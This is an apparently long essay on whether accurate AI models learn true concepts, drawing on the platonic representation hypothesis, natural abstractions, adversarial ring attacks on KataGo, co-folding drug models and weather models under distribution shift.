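The position of Mars relative to the Earth is **m** − **e**, where **m** and **e** are the positions of Mars and the Earth relative to the Sun. If we treat both orbits as circles, **m** goes around a large circle once in a Martian year and −**e** goes around a smaller one once in an Earth year. Adding them gives a deferent (the large circle) and an epicycle (the small one). Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars had a radius of 39.5 units and its deferent 60, a ratio of 0.658, while the actual ratio of the Earth's orbit to that of Mars is 0.656. Ptolemy, who denied that the Earth had an orbit, had therefore measured the relative sizes of the two orbits to within half a per cent.

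Ptolemy could not work out how far away a planet was from its directions in the sky, however accurate, because doubling the size of both circles in his model of the planet leaves those directions unchanged. He placed both of Venus's circles between the Earth and the Sun, which would mean that we never see Venus more than half lit. In 1610, Galileo saw it almost fully lit through his telescope.

This fits structural realism well, but only the later theory shows us which relations survived. Astronomers in Ptolemy's time had no comparable way to tell that the ratio of the circles would last and the arrangement of Venus would not. To certify a current theory, a structural realist needs to identify the lasting part in advance.

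### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and with different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real world. The paper relates its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view Laudan criticized, which holds that science is converging on the truth.

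Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them, so broader training should leave less room for models to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

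Two networks may have different numbers of activations, with no obvious correspondence between them, so researchers usually compare relations instead. For each input i, they find the k other inputs with the most similar activations in network A, and do the same in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. If the networks share two of an input's ten neighbours, that input scores 0.2. Rotating all of a network's activations together leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because that is a harmless relabelling.

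Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they compared the nearest neighbours, meaning the other items that each model represented as most similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. They would have shared about 0.1 out of ten by chance, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong.

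They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and each sense turns every event into its own distinct observation, so no information is lost. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under some further conditions, the similarity it ends up assigning to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

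log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is log 4 if two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Different senses only rename the events, so a network that sees and a network that reads arrive at the same similarities. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues derived a layout of colours from how often they occur together in images, and it roughly matched both the layout derived from text and the way people perceive colours.

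Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the assumption that no information is lost fails for real text and images. More importantly, the networks converge only on how often events occur together, so the "reality" in the theorem is closer to a table of correlations than to a set of laws. Worlds with different causal structures can have the same statistics, as with the triplets of cause and effects that Mohammadpour and Franke studied.

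### Disputes over the measures

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways similarity scores can rise without any real agreement between models. Scores that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), are higher for wider networks even when the activations are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

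Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer had the right ones, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They took a threshold τ that unrelated pairings would rarely exceed and converted each observed score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s was below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which is that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

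The agreement about neighbours may also be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original experiment used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an input's nearest neighbour was often not very similar to it. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million examples, the score between images and text for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, although one of those pairs was two sizes of the same language model. The score between images and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection,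 at 1 per cent of its size.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models still align better with vision models as they become more capable. The trend did not continue when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, where newer models scored higher but were no more aligned with vision. It continued in part on two measures closer to text prediction. The researchers conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

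*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on a larger scale, using a network of links that connects all the inputs by the shortest possible total distance. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the simplest neighbour score. They argue that the rival studies disagree largely because some measures are stricter than others. For instance, two models with the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

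Shi and colleagues also question the correction for shuffled captions. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such reversals to taking the best score over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores still rose with size. It is therefore unresolved whether networks converge on the same distances between items, but there is good evidence that they represent roughly the same items as neighbours. These scores only compare networks with one another, so they don't measure how well any network matches the world.

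### Fifty-nine models of matter

Scientific models allow a better test because they make predictions about matter, and it is clear which models are more accurate. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms as input, some take molecules written as strings of characters, and others take protein sequences or structures. A few are general language models.

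Models with very different inputs represented small molecules in similar ways. Models given strings and models given atomic positions had more similar representations than vision and language models did in the original work on the platonic hypothesis. For materials, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to that of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

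Shared training data could also produce much of this trend. The test materials came from the OMat24 collection, which many of the models, including UMA Medium, had trained on. Training on OMat24 should make a model more accurate on OMat24, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that it also makes models more alike. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more similar than two with the same design but different training data. Shared data explains less of the trend within families of models, where larger and more accurate versions were also more similar to UMA Medium.

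The materials models learn to predict energies computed with density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating the behaviour of electrons. If every model learned these energies perfectly, they would all reproduce the approximation's errors.

MACE-OFF, which was trained on small molecules, was among the best models at predicting their energies, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and note that one of the models it differed from did much better on a broader test. This may be right, but accuracy on small molecules still did not guarantee the common representation.

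The results for unfamiliar structures are stronger evidence against the idea that agreement between models indicates truth. Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large, complex molecules from another collection, OMol25. Nearly all of the models predicted energies badly, and their representations collapsed into similar ones that left out important chemical information. On measures that consider all the inputs together, the models' representations were more alike for these molecules than for familiar materials. They also grouped by model design instead of by training data. The researchers conclude that current models do not yet encode "truly universal structure".

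### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more theoretical case for convergence, based on the world rather than on networks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones.

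Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that bears on the third claim. Suppose that Alice and Bob have different models but assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent, Λ, is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂;
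- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the details of one portion from the details of a distant one.

If Alice's latent Λ is natural, then any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. The proof for the exact case starts from redundancy, which means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Λ therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's latent.

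Only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable from any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that every possible Bob can work out must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Either batch is almost always enough to tell whether the other had more heads or tails, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this majority.

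These results assume that Alice and Bob already agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. They do not imply that a natural latent exists, and often none does. In Mohammadpour and Franke's triplets, the hidden cause is not a natural latent for the two effects, because it can't be worked out from one effect alone.

The theorem also does not guarantee that Bob has a concept of temperature. Bob's latent can be the raw observation, in which case he may only be able to calculate the temperature from the motions of many molecules. Like a successful probe, the theorem shows that the information is available, but not that Bob uses it. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that satisfy mediation, but they do not prove this.

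Natural latents do not distinguish Kepler's account from Newton's either. Let X₁ and X₂ be two long stretches of a planet's undisturbed path. Each stretch determines the ellipse and the planet's timing along it, which together determine the other stretch. The ellipse with its timing is therefore a natural latent, and so is any re-expression of it as positions and velocities. The theorem guarantees that Kepler and Newton could translate each other's descriptions of the orbit, but it gives no reason to prefer the law of gravity.

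In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is only one natural set of them. Competing schools within a science count against the stronger claim. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars and have great difficulty with maps drawn from above. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that different minds may use different natural abstractions, and that people who have never met snow will have no concept of it. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. On this view, Polynesian navigators and Western map-readers could both have natural concepts and still fail to understand each other.

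### Shared data, shared designs or a shared world

Networks might agree because they have found the same structure in the world, or because people trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may favour systems that resemble human thinking, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. People also decide what to photograph and write about, so a vision model and a language model may agree about cars partly because both learned from data shaped by people's interest in cars. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured alignment may reflect chance correlations.

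This objection does not by itself defeat the hypothesis, because datasets can be similar as a result of coming from the same world. To test whether models still agree when their data were obtained in different ways, researchers could train them on datasets with no examples, instruments or methods of calculation in common, then compare them on material new to all of them. MACE-OFF is a preliminary case, since its training molecules and their energies came from a different source, and it did not converge with the other models.

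Comparing two kinds of data is more informative when neither depends on people's descriptions. Pictures and captions are a poor choice because people write the captions to describe the pictures. Radar images and sound recordings of the same storms would be better. Koepke and colleagues tested a video model and an audio model, but still compared them with language models. More capable language models aligned slightly better with the video model, but no better with the audio model.

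Researchers can also try to translate between two sets of representations without knowing which items correspond. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes attempts to do this using only the internal geometry of each set, and extends the approach to recordings from people's brains. Success would be strong evidence of a common geometry, but it would not show where that geometry came from, because people have similar brains and live in similar surroundings.

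Simulated worlds offer the most direct test, because researchers know the true states and can control the data. They could train networks of several designs on data from different sensors, with the same false pattern planted in all of it. If the networks agreed about the false pattern as much as about the real states, their agreement would reflect the data rather than the world. Researchers could also check whether the networks that agree most have the right structure. Existing experiments give reason to doubt that more accurate models converge on true concepts. The Othello models that Yuan and Søgaard compared resembled one another even though they still made many illegal moves. Liu and colleagues' more accurate orbit network was the Keplerian one, so increasingly accurate networks trained on long, noisy histories might well converge on a Keplerian model.

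## Can a superhuman predictor rely on a wrong concept?

Most of the networks discussed so far worked on problems whose answers researchers already knew. A system that outperforms experts is harder to check because nobody can reliably judge its individual answers. Its record of success may therefore be the main reason to trust it.

AI systems are close to superhuman accuracy in forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that they took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked the forecasters individually.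 The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on another set of questions, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

Events eventually show whether a forecast was good, but not whether the reasoning behind it was. *Not So Fast*, a dissent from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". A program that copied those prices would be as accurate as the market without modeling what causes the events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says it is an open question how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can observe what the market would have done if the other had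 won.

So the forecasting results show great skill but little about the concepts behind it. Go provides better evidence about a model's concepts, because the rules of the game determine which judgements are right.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which makes judging which groups are safe a large part of the skill.

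KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, training produced an adversary that used a different one. It gets KataGo to form a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures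 it. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing Go well. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave no useful warning, since it typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

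People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the trick against both, and against FineArt and Sai. Several superhuman programs would have wrongly agreed that the ring was safe, which is a reason to be cautious about treating agreement between strong models as evidence of truth.

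### What goes wrong with a ring

KataGo seems to have a concept of a safe group that matches the real one almost everywhere but fails on large rings. Some losing positions alone would not show that its concept is wrong, because no program plays a game as complex as Go perfectly. But KataGo's errors on these rings share a simple description, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the activations in much the same places. This suggests where the network handles rings but doesn't show what it computes there.

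*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) discusses an explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on larger groups.

The network could miscount a group's liberties, for example, if it counted them by passing a running total from stone to stone. This would count each liberty once along a line of stones, but a ring has no end, so the total could keep circulating and count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties would appear to have six after two circuits and nine after three. The method would be right for every group without a large loop, and it would be simpler than one that kept track of which liberties it had already counted.

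Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the vulnerability by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points in a single layer. With enough search, it played at about the level of top professionals. It still lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary fine-tuned against it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect that self-play is responsible, although a transformer might also learn a shortcut like the running total. Nobody has yet identified the computation in either kind of network.

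### Attempts to repair the concept

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against a network using 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

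Tseng and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The table compares the defended programs at 65,536 visits. The first result comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | Wins for a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
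| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The win rates show that none of the defences removed the weakness, but they cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers trained a different adversary against each program. All four adversaries used rings, with variations in size, position and contents that people find minor. The adversary that won 42 per cent of its games took about a quarter as much computing power to train as the program it attacked.

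The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an earlier starting point, and it won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and substantially reduces the original adversary's average success rate from 70.44 per cent. But KataGo's first defence also worked well against the original adversary, so a new design needs testing against an adversary trained to beat it. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

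The repairs suggest that the programs learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to a larger ring or one in another corner.

### Why a long record did not expose the error

Let f be the share of positions in which a dangerous ring matters, e₁ the program's error rate on them and e₀ its error rate on the rest. Its overall error rate is

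(1 − f)e₀ + f e₁.

Suppose such rings matter in one position in 10,000, and the program always misjudges those positions and is wrong about the winner in 10 per cent of the others. Its overall error rate is then 10.009 per cent, which no ordinary test would distinguish from 10 per cent. The same program does worse against an adversary that brings about the rare position in almost every game.

Self-play makes the error even harder to find. KataGo's network learns to predict the winner of games in which it plays both sides. If the network rates a ring as safe, the opponent has little reason to attack it. The ring survives, its owner may well win, and the result appears to confirm the rating. Millions of such games could reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it.

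Human games did little to expose the weakness either. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in them, although a player who knows the method can reliably create one. Players had used KataGo as a partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their adversary did. People who use a program to find their own mistakes have difficulty noticing the program's mistakes, because they assume its evaluations are correct.

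### Does a model of drug binding learn physics?

Similar tests are possible in chemistry, even though it lacks Go's short list of legal moves and an opponent who looks for errors. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, a folded chain of amino acids. The attaching molecule is called a ligand, and the place where it fits is the binding site. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together.

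These models are very accurate on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that one of them, AlphaFold3, placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in 80.5 per cent of cases, or 93.2 per cent when given the binding site. (An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom.) AutoDock Vina, an older physics-based program, reaches about 60 per cent when given the site.

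Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models by destroying binding sites. One of their proteins was CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule with negatively charged phosphate groups. Positively charged amino acids in the site help to hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they used glycine, which has almost no side chain. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site. In the last they used amino acids that differed as much as possible from the originals in size and polarity. They also ran detailed simulations of the forces between atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay in each site:

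| Change to the binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four placed ATP in the site |
| Glycine | 0.42 | All four kept ATP there, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two kept ATP entirely in the site; the others moved it but still favoured the site |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | All four kept ATP in the site |

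The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often stay bound. The other two results are much stronger evidence. Several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The same thing happened with proteins other than CDK2. Three of the models kept a ligand in nearly the same place on MEK1, a protein absent from their training data, after each of the three changes. The researchers then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes, and more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the changes. Its confidence scores were little help in telling which predictions should have changed.

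The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the site. The researchers also say Chai-1 responded as expected when it ejected a glucose molecule after a single small chemical change, but their own simulations give that molecule an 81 per cent chance of staying bound. A model that moves a ligand when its chemistry changes has not necessarily learned the relevant physics.

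Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failures. Most co-folding models receive the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins, and the known structures of similar ones. Changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change which relatives the search finds, so much of the input stays the same. The models may in effect be using the rule that a ligand goes where ligands usually go in this family of proteins. That rule works very well for natural proteins, since relatives tend to have similar binding sites, but it doesn't explain why the ligand stays there.

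Two objections limit what the experiment can establish. The expected answers came from simulations rather than laboratory measurements of the altered proteins. The model also has to place the ligand somewhere, even if the ligand would not bind, so its usual site may be a reasonable default. Neither objection justifies predicting overlapping atoms, but the test would be fairer if the model could predict that the ligand does not bind.

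More recent work supports the worry about familiarity. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on how closely a test case resembles their training data. When they fail, they sometimes never generate the correct position and sometimes generate it but rank another one higher. The models may still be useful in drug discovery. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that the older AlphaFold2 seemed less suitable than experimental structures in tests on known ligands. But when researchers used it to search for new ligands, it led to about as many as the experimental structures did, and they were of similar quality.

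### Learning chess from AlphaZero

A superhuman system can also have sound concepts, including some that experts lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a broad range of human chess concepts and found many of them in the network. They also traced when each concept appeared during training and in which part of the network.

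This is better evidence for convergence than the similarity between vision and language models, because AlphaZero had only the game in common with human players and could not have copied the concepts from them. But the probes do not show whether AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and they cannot find concepts that people lack.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero, checked that they were new and teachable, and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions, and all four became better at solving similar ones. The result shows that humans can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts that go beyond human theory. With only four players, the study gives little idea of how much others would benefit, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

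Teaching a concept successfully also does not prove that it is correct. If the solution to each position is the move AlphaZero chooses, students can improve their scores by learning to pick the same moves, whether or not those moves are right. The same method applied to KataGo in 2021 might have taught professionals that large rings are safe, which would have improved their scores on KataGo's positions but made them easier to beat.

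### What a track record supports

Suppose a predictor has been right in n independent cases, all from the same source. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 correct answers in a row, a user can be fairly confident that the predictor's error rate is below 0.3 per cent for cases from the same source. This is a strong reason to rely on the next answer, even if the user does not know how the predictor works. It is also a reason to prefer the predictor to an expert with a worse record.

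The calculation does not cover cases someone chose because the predictor might fail on them, and it may not hold when conditions change. It also does not show that the predictor's errors will be small or scattered. The remaining 0.3 per cent might all come from one kind of case, which the predictor gets wrong every time with high confidence.

A model's predictive accuracy supports its concepts only to the extent that rival concepts would have made it less accurate. In ordinary games of Go, a program that miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups would play almost as well as one that counts them correctly. Similarly, a model that had learned only the binding patterns typical of a protein family would do almost as well on natural proteins as one that had learned the physics of binding. A biologist can reasonably use AlphaFold3's prediction for a familiar protein as a starting point. But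 it would be a mistake to conclude from its predictions that a redesigned site still binds ATP, because the model predicts much the same thing whether or not the site could hold ATP.

Concepts extracted from a superhuman system are therefore best treated as hypotheses. These concepts, and any explanation the system gives of them, need to be checked against something other than the system's own judgement. For example, players could test a new chess idea in games against strong opponents who know about it and are trying to refute it, since the rules of chess decide who wins.

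## What kind of accuracy supports trust in new conditions?

A long run of correct answers limits how often a predictor can be wrong, but only on cases from the same source. People who deploy a predictor usually need to know how well it will work under different conditions, such as at another hospital or in a warmer climate. Accuracy can support trust in those conditions only if it holds under the relevant changes.

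### One test score and two error rates

Let P be the distribution that supplied the training and test data, and Q the distribution of cases after deployment. If ℓ(f(x), y) is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y, the predictor f has two expected losses:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over cases from P and Q. A held-out score estimates R_P. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to R_Q.

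Suppose two programs predict whether a delivery will arrive late. In the test data, 99 per cent of journeys take place in dry weather and 1 per cent in snow. The company then expands to a region where it snows on half of all journeys:

| Program | Errors in dry weather | Errors in snow | Errors on the test data | Errors in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| B | 4.6% | 44.6% | 5.0% | 24.6% |

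The company could have predicted the last column. If only the mix of inputs changes, then

R_Q(f) = E_P[(q(x) / p(x)) ℓ(f(x), y)],

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under P and Q. Each snowy journey in the test data simply counts 50 times as much. But the formula requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. If the test data contained no snow at all, program B would look slightly better than A, and no reweighting could reveal how badly it does in snow.

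### Equal scores from the same recipe

A single training procedure can produce two programs like these. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar held-out scores. Suppose a program estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the thermometers always agreed during training, every choice of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is perfect on held-out data. If the second thermometer then fails and reads 0 in a room at 20 degrees, the weights (1, 0) still give 20, while (½, ½) gives 10 and (0, 1) gives 0. All these weights fit the data equally well, so the choice among them may have depended on the random numbers used to start training.

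D'Amour and colleagues studied practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and predicting patients' health from their records. They retrained each system with arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed, that left its held-out score the same. Then they ran stress tests, which compared performance across subgroups, measured it on deliberately altered data, or compared predictions for pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In every application, retrained versions with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

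Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped on the test data, so the most accurate predictor had to use them. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the right structure would score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

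*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator, a network that imitates a slower numerical model of the ocean, on simulated conditions from 6,000 years ago. These conditions differ from today's mainly in the pattern of influences at the ocean's surface, and their values are not far outside the training data. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but had difficulty with interactions deep in the ocean. Versions from later in training did not reliably do better on the ancient climate, even when their mean squared error had improved.

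### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers can also create new conditions by removing part of the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event that is too rare to appear in the records. The team used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

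The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained another version of the model after removing the same amount of data at random from samples without strong cyclones. They trained each version from five random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

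The control version forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures only slightly below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed this failure, because its scores for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones were similar to those of the other versions, and it predicted the paths of the strong storms about as well.

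This version's training data did include pressures below 988 hectopascals, in many storms outside the tropics, but those storms did not help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean did help the model forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong Western Pacific cyclones and the other without strong North Atlantic cyclones. Both correctly forecast that Category 5 storms in the region where they had seen no strong cyclones would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the one trained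 on all the data. It had learned something about strong cyclones that did not depend on where they occurred.

That knowledge was still not the physics of a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone's centre approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. The forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even those from the version trained on all the data. So a model can forecast the strength of the most extreme storms fairly well while violating a basic relation between their winds and pressures.

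### What later weather models can do

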